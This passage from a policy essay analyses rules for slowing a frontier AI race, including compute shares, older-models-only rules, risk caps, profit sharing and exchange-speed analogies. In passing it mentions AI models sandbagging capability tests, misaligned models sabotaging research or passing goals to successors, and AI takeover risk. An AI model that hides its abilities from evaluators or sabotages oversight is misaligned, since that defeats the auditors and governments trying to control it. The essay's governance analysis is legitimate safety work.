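If x is 10, which includes the remaining 5% and the leakage, the takeoff lasts 28 months, compared with 33 months without the leakage. Cutting research computing power to a fifth therefore adds only ten months, partly because the total keeps growing.

In a newer proposal from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research instead, at 15% of each company's computing power. Independent auditors would verify regular disclosures of how each company uses its computers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put more durable rules in place.

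### More safety research without a speed limit

In the racing model with three developers, Gan tested a rule that requires only the safety share. Raising everyone's share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the developers respond by racing faster. Safety research makes speed less dangerous, so they increase capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which is all they have left. A government might still be tempted by this rule, since companies would have less reason to resist it.

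If they had kept capability research at 50%, the chance would have fallen to about 46%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Real developers would probably respond less strongly, because spending 75% on capability research would leave nothing for serving customers, and the model doesn't include what customers pay during the race.

Most of the remaining danger comes from speed that the rule did not limit. The table combines results from Gan's two papers. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power makes the takeoff last 30 months.

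| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe with 5% on safety | Chance of catastrophe with 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 54% |
| 7.7% of computing power | 47% | 16% |

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

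### Only older models for AI research

Under the third option, a company could use an AI model in its AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The company could still train new models and sell them immediately. Auditors would look at what each model was doing and decide whether that work counted as AI research.

If the rule exempted testing and monitoring, a company might describe its research as one of those. It might also dispute the starting date. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post thought it would be difficult to say when training ends. If updates didn't restart the nine months, a company could declare a model finished and keep improving it during that time.

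This is the closest of the four options to a speed bump, because it imposes a wait rather than a permanent ban. After building a better model, developers must wait before using it to build the next one, which is how a leading developer could extend its lead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and that each month of research adds capability equal to 10% of that of the model assisting with it. Without the rule, both developers use their newest models for research and improve by 10% a month, so A's three-month lead makes its model 33% more capable than B's.

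With a nine-month rule, progress eventually settles at about 6% a month. At that pace, a nine-month-old model is only 59% as capable as the newest one, and 10% of 59% is about 6%. A's three-month lead now puts it only 19% ahead. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for much faster progress.

| Monthly progress without the rule | Monthly progress with the rule | A's advantage without the rule | A's advantage with the rule |
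|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 33% | 19% |
| 30% | 11% | 120% | 38% |

A's lead still lasts three months, just as delaying every order equally on an exchange leaves the fastest sniper as far ahead as before. But the delay slows every step in which one model helps build the next, so A can do less in that time.

The rule also has more effect when progress is fast. It slows progress by about 40% in the first row and by more than 60% in the second. The project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to sceptics, since anyone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up research should expect it to have little effect.

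In the project's projections, the older-models rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later than minimum shares of computing power would. Applying Gan's equations to the two rules gives the same pattern. In the table, the halfway point is midway between the capability levels at the start and end of the takeoff.

| Rule | Months to the halfway point | Months from there to the end | Total |
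|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Minimum shares, with leakage | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Models at least nine months old | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

The older-models rule adds less time overall but doubles the length of the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger if development runs at full speed. According to the project, the rule would also delay the point when a badly aligned model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor, and it would probably give the public access to new models before companies used them for AI research.

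*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law and the steps Anthropic was already taking. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and Anthropic now waits 14 days. In the illustration, a 90-day wait would slow progress from 10% a month to about 8%, and a 14-day wait would hardly slow it.

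Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. In August, the group's members had disagreed about whether to slow development aggressively and immediately. By December, the group wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to allow time for an agreement with China.

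### A cap on risk

The fourth option would limit the danger itself. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over some coming period. The government would average the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and might require the average to stay below 1% a month.

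A company could meet the cap however it liked, such as by slowing down, withdrawing a model that misbehaved, or switching to an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient. The other options give companies no credit for the last two. The project thinks the cap would be the best option if governments could carry it out well.

The figure of 1% comes from the project's worked example, in which the cap leaves a 40% chance of an AI takeover. That is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, the average would have to be about 0.6% to give the same 40%. The project acknowledges that either figure is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

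The main objection is that these estimates depend on judgment. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and nobody could prove that an estimate was biased. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, whereas limits on computing power apply equally to everyone, and breaking them leaves clearer evidence. A monthly cap may also do little for safety research that takes years to produce results.

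Existing assessments fall short of what the cap would need. METR's risk report gives no numerical estimates. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post also noted that Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to restrict training. The project replied that regulators could use several assessors and begin with simpler rules while the assessors gain experience. Mowshowitz is most interested in this option despite the difficulty.

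Even with perfect risk assessments, a government could not know how long a cap on risk would delay development. If it limited computing power instead, it would fix the pace but leave the danger uncertain. In Gan's main case, capping each company's risk at about 1.6% a month delays development by up to 12 months, which is about as long as the project thinks the United States could tolerate. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same cap delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months.

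The delay is so sensitive because, without safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. In the main case, companies would need at least 17 months to meet the cap, even if they used all their computing power for safety research.

### Whether to slow down early or late

The project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research and government. Minimum shares add most of their extra time early, which the project counts as a weakness.

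Gan's results mostly favour slowing down early. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan adjusts every rule so that it delays progress by at most about 12 months. In the main case, research models must therefore be 21 months old under the third option.

| Rule | Main case | Safety research half as productive | Safety research improves with total computing power |
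|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, with freed computing power going to customers | 63% | 67% | 58% |
| Stop, with freed computing power going to safety research | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| Minimum shares | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Older models only | 68% | 81% | 39% |
| Cap on risk | 65% | 96% | 1% |

In the main case, what companies learn from early safety research protects every later model. If development slows late, models that are already dangerous stay in use for longer, and when safety research is weak, the extra months add more danger than they remove. But if safety research becomes more productive as computing power grows, slowing down late helps much more, and the cap on risk works best.

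The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older-models rule, because Gan leaves safety research at 5% of computing power under that rule but raises it to 25% under the rule setting minimum shares. The project suggests that a government could combine the older-models rule with a minimum share for safety research.

A cap also works much better in Gan's model if companies prepare for it. They could spend the first seven and a half months only on safety research and then develop AI at the usual pace. By then they would own so many more computers that capability research would need only 21% of them. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 65% if companies slow down only after reaching the cap.

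All these figures depend on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

### Progress without much computing power

Under a limit on computing power, researchers can still think of better algorithms that get more out of the same computers. Even in Gan's model, cutting the computing power for capability research to a tenth leaves research about a third as fast for a given model and date. If ideas matter more than Gan assumes, the limit would slow research less.

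The project would deal with this by testing models regularly, including unreleased ones, and tightening the shares if capabilities rose too fast. It suggests a combined score like Epoch AI's, with some private tests that companies could not prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should reveal any hidden abilities.

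Discoveries that companies are not allowed to use could also accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a long slowdown would leave behind unused computing power and untried algorithms. A group that secretly broke the rules could use them all at once and might have superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a week. Forethought was criticising the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown. A domestic slowdown would last only a year or so, much less than the international one, so less should build up.

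In Gan's model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the beginning has more computing power when it resumes, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. But the result depends on the assumption that the speed of an advance doesn't affect how dangerous it is. If faster advances are more dangerous, the pause could make catastrophe more likely.

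### The cost of waiting

Slower development delays whatever good AI would do, including the medical benefits that companies promise. Gan measures the value of the services that customers lose, which is part of the harm from delay. In the plan that begins with seven and a half months of safety research, customers lose about half the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 4% over five years. If the government has to allow for safety research being only 69% as productive, the five-year loss rises to 13%, and customers get nothing until the takeoff ends after 30 months.

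Limits on the speed of development would be harder to justify if AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected. To avoid imposing them too soon, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. Companies that crossed it would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety work.

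In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project saw a risk in waiting for a milestone such as the Automated Coder, because companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that AI had reached that one. The project recommended trying a safety share of 5% to 20% straight away, so that auditors and companies could work out the details before they needed a stricter rule.

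## Rules that share discoveries or the prize

A government could change what developers gain by going faster than their rivals, rather than limit how fast they go. It could make them share their discoveries or the winner's profits, charge them for speed, or encourage them to join forces.

### Publishing every discovery

In the racing model described earlier, each developer keeps its discoveries private. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer immediately publishes each finding about capabilities. All of them then work from the same knowledge and finish the takeoff on the same day, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize.

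Publication also leads each developer to take the whole danger into account. Suppose again that three developers each expect 200 units, and that delaying the whole industry by a month would cut the total hazard by 1%. If one developer holds back a month's worth of research, all three finish about ten days later. That developer gains about 0.7 units from greater safety and loses about 0.2 from the delay, so holding back is worthwhile. If discoveries were private, it would gain the same amount from greater safety but lose 5.5 units by holding back.

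With N developers, one developer's restraint brings it 1/N of the safety and 1/N of the delay that a common rule would. It holds back if:

V / N ≥ r / N

This simplifies to V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule. Developers who chose their own pace would therefore go as slowly as they would under that rule, and in Gan's main case the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

Traders already have equal access to the news that sets off their races, but they still race because the exchange gives the whole profit to the first firm to act on it. Gan's result assumes that a published finding moves every developer forward immediately, so it leaves out any race to act on the findings. Real developers would still have to rewrite their code and train new models, and those with more spare chips would finish sooner.

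Being first to use published findings would probably be worth less in AI than in trading. If customers can switch easily, a developer that turns a published method into a product a week before its rivals gains only about a week of extra sales.

Letting companies delay publication would bring back part of the race. A deadline shortens a lead only if it forces a company to publish before its rivals would have caught up anyway. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the leading models, so if companies had six months to publish, they would mostly publish methods that others had already matched. Leads between the top companies can be as short as two weeks, and shortening those would require a deadline of less than two weeks.

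Each developer would also do best by reading everybody else's findings and withholding its own. Auditors may not know that a company has withheld a paper. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, so companies would face pressure to break the rule from the start. Anthropic has already cut evidence from METR's report because it might help rivals.

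Sharing could speed up research, since developers would stop repeating one another's work. Gan assumes that three developers who publish everything advance no faster than each would alone. If their research instead added up perfectly, and they kept spending half their computing power on it, Gan's equations would give a takeoff of about 12 and a half months instead of 18. Publication is therefore dangerous if developers don't slow down in response to the weaker incentive.

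Gan's model leaves out foreign developers, who could also read the published findings. Publication would shrink any American lead over China, and American companies would then think they had less time to spend on safety. They could instead share findings only with one another, but thousands of employees would then have access to every company's secrets, and any employee could leak them.

The model also covers only the risk of AI escaping human control, not deliberate misuse. Published methods would help anyone with enough chips build a dangerous AI. If companies also had to publish the AI models themselves, misuse would be even easier. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

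Companies would also have less reason to make useful discoveries if rivals could copy them immediately. Publication doesn't reduce the industry's earnings in the model, but in a real market, companies selling near-identical products would compete on price and lose much of their profit.

### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI. It could also slow the race, depending on who receives the money.

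Suppose that the three developers are each worth 100 and compete for a prize of 300, and that the winner must give a share s of the prize to the two losers. The winner keeps 300 × (1 − s), and each loser gets 150 × s. For N developers and a prize P, a developer gains this much by winning instead of losing:

P × (1 − s × N / (N − 1))

Suppose three competitors race for a prize of 300, and the winner gives a share s of it to the two losers, split equally. If s is one third, the winner keeps 200 and each loser gets 50, so winning is worth 150 more than losing, instead of 300 more. If s is two thirds, all three get 100, and winning is worth no more than losing. If the winner gave one third to the public instead, the losers would get nothing, and winning would still be worth 200 more than losing.

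Giving to the public also lowers each developer's expected gain from 200 to about 167, so developers would have less to lose in a catastrophe and would do less to avoid one. Sharing among rivals does not change their total stake.

The table applies Gan's conditions to several ways of sharing.

| Who receives what | Extra gain from winning | Smallest V that justifies another month | Chance of catastrophe |
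|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 300 | 8.3% | 75% |
| Public gets a third of all earnings | 200 | 8.3% | 75% |
| Public gets a third of the prize | 200 | 6.8% | About 65% |
| Public gets two thirds of the prize | 100 | 4.5% | 49% |
| Rivals get a third of the prize | 150 | 4.5% | 49% |
| Rivals get two thirds of the prize | 0 | 0.75% | 12% |

A flat charge on all earnings does not change the pace of the race, because it reduces the gain from winning and the loss from a catastrophe by the same proportion. Sharing with the public slows the race only if the charge falls more heavily on the prize than on ordinary earnings. Even then, giving the public two thirds of the prize slows the race only as much as giving rivals one third. A windfall clause that took a small percentage of very large profits would do little to slow the race.

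A steep charge would be hard to design because company accounts don't separate profit earned by being ahead from profit earned by having a good product. A company that gives most of its extra profit to its rivals has little reason to make a better model than theirs. The payments might also attract companies seeking the losers' share, and in Gan's model each additional developer makes the race more dangerous.

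*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, examines profit sharing between two rivals that could both deploy AGI now. Suppose deployment has a 60% chance of success, and success is worth 50 to the first to deploy. Deploying costs 10, and each rival loses 100 if it fails, whichever one deployed.

Without sharing, a rival that deploys first expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 − 10, or −20. One that lets the other go first expects −40, so each would rather go first, even though it expects a loss. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter them, because both suffer it equally whoever goes first. If the loss from failure were 200 instead of 100, the figures would be −60 and −80, and going first would still be better by 20.

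If the winner had to give the loser half of the 50, going first would bring −35 and going second −25, so both would wait. Tan also derives the smallest share that would make them wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. With I as the cost of deploying, D as each side's loss from a catastrophe and q as the chance of failure, the share is:

q × D / (I + 2 × q × D)

Here it is 40/90, or about 44%. Neither rival would then want to go first until success was worth 150.

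With an even split, whoever deployed AGI would bear the whole burden for half the reward, so neither side would ever want to go first, however safe and valuable AGI became. Tan is willing to risk too much delay on the grounds that the harm from it is finite and recoverable, but it isn't recoverable for a patient who dies waiting for a new drug.

Profit sharing may also fail if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls the extra reason this gives a rival to go first a "saviour premium" and calculates it for a race without sharing. In the same example, suppose one rival thinks its own chance of success is 60% but the other's is only 50%. Even if profits are split equally, it expects −35 if it goes first and −37.5 if the other does. It would deploy to protect everyone from its rival, and the rival might think the same way.

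A winner would also have to keep its promise. Tan assumes that AGI gives the winner overwhelming military and economic power. If so, nobody could force it to pay. A windfall clause is more credible when the lead is an ordinary commercial one and courts can still enforce the contract.

Shares in the companies are another way to distribute the money. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI, under stronger corporate governance and a framework set by governments. Wide ownership would spread the profits, but each company would still have reason to beat its rivals for its own shareholders. That competition would weaken only if the same people owned shares in all the companies and made managers serve their combined interest.

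### Charging for speed

Tan also proposes that companies pay a deposit before deploying an AGI and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. They would pay in advance because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect a fine afterward. To align each rival's incentives fully with their joint interest, the deposit would have to be twice the loss a catastrophe would cause one of them. No company or government could pay that much, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some early deployment.

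Tan's proposals need somebody with the power to enforce them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on the same model but makes participation voluntary. A matchmaker would help AI companies find partners for sharing computing power, data and some discoveries. Because each deal would speed up AI development, the matchmaker would charge a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the expected harm to others, and spend the money on alignment research.

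Suppose a deal would bring two companies $10 billion in total, but arranging it themselves would cost them $12 billion, because they would have to find compatible projects, settle who owns the results and check each other's compliance. If the matchmaker could arrange it cheaply, the companies would accept any fee below $10 billion. If the deal raised the chance of a $60 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the right fee would be the expected loss of $6 billion, and the companies would still gain $4 billion.

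If the deal raised that chance by 0.02 points, the right fee would be $12 billion and the companies would decline. That would prevent a harmful deal but raise no money for safety research. Kapelko assumes, without estimating either amount, that large companies would gain far more than any reasonable fee. But even a tiny increase in the probability of a catastrophe can make the right fee enormous.

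The fee also fails to affect most of the race, because it applies only to the extra speed from deals the matchmaker arranges. A company that speeds up alone by buying more chips pays nothing. A tax on capability research would cover that company too, but a government would again have to enforce it.

Two companies that met through the matchmaker might arrange their next deal privately to avoid the fee. Kapelko would exclude them from future deals, which should deter them if they expect many more. Near the end of the race, when few deals remain, they would lose much less by being excluded.

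The plan also depends on how much of the alignment research makes models more capable. If too much does, the matchmaker speeds up the race through both the deals and the grants. Kapelko proves that beyond a critical level of this leakage, arranging more deals can't make safety research catch up in time. Below that level, doubling the budget in the stricter version of the model shortens the time safety research needs by only about 30%, because knowledge takes time to build up.

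To limit the leakage, the matchmaker would fund only projects whose results correlate little with models' general scores on capability tests. That correlation would be hard to judge before a project had produced results, and Kapelko accepts that some safety research cannot be cleanly separated from capability research. The matchmaker would also have to estimate how much each deal speeds up AI and what a catastrophe would cost. Kapelko compares this to estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage from a tonne of emissions.

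Kapelko's main result is that the fund would eventually stop companies from racing at an expected loss. The proof requires the loser to receive some share of the prize. If the winner took everything, companies would race at a loss until AI was perfectly safe. National AI programmes might refuse to take part, and governments could press companies to stay out too.

### Joining forces

Rivals working together on one project would have no reason to race one another. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

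It is now unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and according to Euronews (2026) they contain nothing about stepping aside for another project. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those principles. The charter stayed on the company's website after the new principles were published, but OpenAI has not explained how the two relate.

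OpenAI's trigger for helping a rival suits a race in which one company is far ahead. If the top companies are only weeks or months apart, several could have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and it would be unclear who should help whom. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to help.

A promise to help the leader also affects the race before anyone reaches the trigger. The leader could slow down near the end without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But leading would become more valuable, because the leader would gain OpenAI's staff and computers. The two companies' agreement could offset this by giving OpenAI a share of the profits, as a windfall clause would.

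Companies could instead merge earlier, which would reduce the pressure to take resources from safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of limiting computing power depends on how many companies compete. If the market is small enough for companies to expect a profit from AGI, giving each more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, even though AGI arrives sooner. In a more crowded market, doing so makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

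Gan's conditions imply that a single developer would choose the pace of a common rule, V ≥ r, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the industry's losses. In the main case, that would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The developer would still ignore the danger to everyone outside the industry.

Another option is a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. In their model, when a company credibly commits to developing AI more slowly, its rivals slow down too.

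In Gan's model, if one of three developers slowed to the pace a common rule would set, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from slowing all three. A public project that took over one of the three companies might have a similar effect. But if a public project instead started as a fourth competitor and officials then pressed it to win, it would make the race worse.

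In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what companies stand to gain. A profit-sharing rule makes the prize smaller, so it could make companies less likely to follow the example of a cautious public project.

Having fewer developers would also leave fewer people in control of the technology. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, argue in the company's November statement that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in avoiding a forced merger, but the argument also applies to its rivals. With several developers, customers and governments can turn to another company if one abuses its position, and outside researchers can compare the models' behaviour. If there were only one developer, a mistake in its safety methods could affect every advanced model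 in use.

Public ownership would move this power to the government without dispersing it. Officials who controlled the only superintelligence might be able to ignore courts and voters, particularly if they had developed it in secret. The wide shareholding that Bostrom proposes would spread the profits more easily than it would spread control of the AI. Other countries might also start their own projects rather than depend on a single foreign one, replacing a race between companies with one between governments.

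## Who profits from the race, and who could change the rules

Those best placed to adopt the rules described so far may earn money from the race. Stock exchanges are the clearest example.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) ask why no large exchange has adopted batch auctions. They start with how exchanges earn money. Any American exchange can trade any listed share, and traders can easily compare prices across exchanges, so an exchange that charges a little more per trade quickly loses business. In 2015 the average fee per side of a trade was about $0.0001 a share, or one cent on 100 shares. Online markets for tickets or food delivery commonly charge 10% to 30%.

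Selling speed is much more profitable. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and co-location, the right for a trading firm to place its computers beside the exchange's own. A firm racing to snipe a quote on Nasdaq gains nothing from having computers at the New York Stock Exchange, so each exchange is the only seller of speed on its own market. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from speed in 2015. If that total grew by 10% a year, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

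An exchange that ended the race would lose this income, but it might earn more from trading fees. Suppose two exchanges each earn $40 million a year from selling speed and nothing from trading fees. If one switches to batches, investors there no longer lose money to sniping, so they move their trading to it and the other exchange earns nothing. The exchange that switched can then collect part of what investors save, say $100 million a year, in trading fees.

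| Designs the two exchanges use | First exchange's yearly income | Second exchange's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both continuous | $40 million | $40 million |
| First uses batches, second continuous | $100 million | $0 |
| Both use batches | $0 | $0 |

The second exchange can then copy the first and win customers back with a slightly lower fee. The two undercut each other until the fee is close to zero. Neither can sell speed any longer, so both are worse off than when they started.

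The exchanges face a prisoner's dilemma in which their cooperation hurts investors. Each could gain by being the first to switch away from continuous trading, but because each expects the others to copy it, they can all put off switching for years without any agreement. If future income is discounted at 10% a year, earning $40 million a year forever from continuous trading is worth $400 million today. An exchange that switched and earned $100 million a year would need more than five years without imitators to match that.

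A new exchange has no speed income to lose. If it cost $25 million to set up, it would recover the money in three months at the same rate. But its investors would have to believe that rivals would take at least three months to copy it.

Budish and colleagues therefore think regulators could give the market a "push" rather than wait for it to solve the problem or order every exchange to use batches. A regulator could protect the first exchange to use batches from imitators for a limited period, or make it cheaper and less risky to start one. By their rough calculation, the push could be very small compared with the cost of the race.

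In the model, investors notice the better market and move to it easily. Europe's periodic auctions have attracted business, which supports that assumption, though many of their users were looking for an alternative to dark pools.

### What American regulators allowed

In 2014 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, said she was wary of rules meant to identify an optimal trading speed. She preferred to let exchanges try their own solutions, including batch auctions. The SEC still had to approve each one, and its decisions on speed bumps depended largely on which traders they delayed.

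IEX's equal delay of 350 microseconds came first. American rules protect an exchange's quotes only if traders can access them immediately. Other exchanges may not trade at prices worse than a protected quote. IEX's opponents argued that a quote behind a deliberate delay didn't qualify for protection. On 17 June 2016 the SEC approved IEX as an exchange and decided that access could still count as immediate if the delay was short enough. Its staff suggested a limit of one millisecond.

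The Chicago Stock Exchange then proposed a delay of the same length that would exempt certain firms if they committed to quoting prices. SEC staff approved the plan in October 2017, but the commissioners suspended the approval within days to review the plan themselves. The exchange withdrew it in 2018, the same year the exchange was bought by the owner of the New York Stock Exchange.

Cboe went further, proposing that its EDGA exchange hold for up to four milliseconds any order that would trade immediately, while letting firms cancel their quotes without delay. The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020. Exchanges may not discriminate unfairly between customers, and the SEC found that Cboe had not justified favouring firms that quote prices over everyone who trades with them.

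Six months later, the SEC allowed IEX to offer an order that displays a fixed price until IEX detects that prices elsewhere are about to move, then automatically becomes less generous. Any trader can use one. Citadel Securities challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court upheld it in July 2022. In 2025 the SEC also allowed IEX to open an options exchange with a speed bump.

The SEC's concern about fairness is reasonable because a selective delay can help quoting firms avoid ordinary investors as well as snipers. But its decisions favoured equal delays, which do the least to end the race.

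### Who could play the exchange's part in AI

No single organisation handles every step in AI development, but frontier developers all need advanced chips, somewhere to run them and permission from governments to operate.

Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the big developers, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to an exchange that sells speed. A developer that fears falling behind buys more chips, and its rivals then need more too. But Google designs its own chips, so Nvidia could not set rules for everyone. A chip maker that refused to supply a racing developer would also lose the sale to a competitor, and it can't easily tell whether a customer is using its chips for research or to answer users' questions.

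Cloud companies, which rent out computers, can see more of what happens on them. They also have more reasons to favour particular developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they can profit from a developer's lead both as shareholders and by selling it computing power. Google also develops competing models of its own.

How much these suppliers would lose from a slower race depends on the rule. If developers had to leave computers idle, they would probably order fewer. A limit on the share of computing used for capability research might cost suppliers little, because developers could use the rest to serve customers. Suppliers would therefore have less reason to oppose such a limit than exchanges have to oppose batches, which would end their sales of speed.

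Investors also stand to gain from rapid progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026, in a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions. These valuations include both the value of useful products and the financial gain from being ahead.

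Governments have the most power. In June 2026, for example, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. But governments also compete with one another. The American strategy of July 2025 was called *Winning the Race*, and in its opening statement, reproduced by Chiang, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. He brought back a voluntary form of safety review 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

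A government with these aims is like an exchange that earns money from speed. It could change the rules, but it would have to give up some of what it hopes to gain from the race. Unlike an exchange, it also has to answer to people who own no shares in an AI company and would suffer in a catastrophe.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

Employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The letter says the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. It asks the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development.

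The letter asks for preparation for future coordination, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed this request and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it too. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The companies' involvement gave the letter more influence, but makes it weaker evidence of what employees would demand against their employers' wishes.

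In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on developers to immediately negotiate a shared framework for pacing development and to let third parties verify that they followed it. The framework would supplement government action, which the letter said would probably be too slow.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman backed a slowdown the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, but that current models could teach them a great deal. He believed that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

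Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
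3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

A company can take only the first step alone. The second step comes closest to a common rule, but Amodei warned that some useful forms of it would be "legally challenging" without government support.

Seventeen days later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan describes its four layers of control. Each company would monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team would make sure those controls worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would examine them, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the results.

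The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't limit the pace of development. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Trump called the document "morally binding", according to Basu, and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called the accord only a start.

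By then, the employees' letter had asked the government for help, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had argued in June that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. The accord left that decision with the companies. Outside audits may still make models safer, and auditors who gain experience under the accord could later help enforce a speed limit. But a developer that signed has as much to gain from getting ahead of its rivals as it had before.

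### What one company can achieve alone

In Gan's model of three racing developers, each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one developer or all three reduce that share. When only one does, the other two then choose the pace that suits them best.

| Share used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one developer adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
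|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In every row, one developer acting alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction that all three would achieve together. This is slightly less than its one-third share of the industry's danger. Because the danger from the three developers adds up, removing one developer's part still leaves a very dangerous race between the other two.

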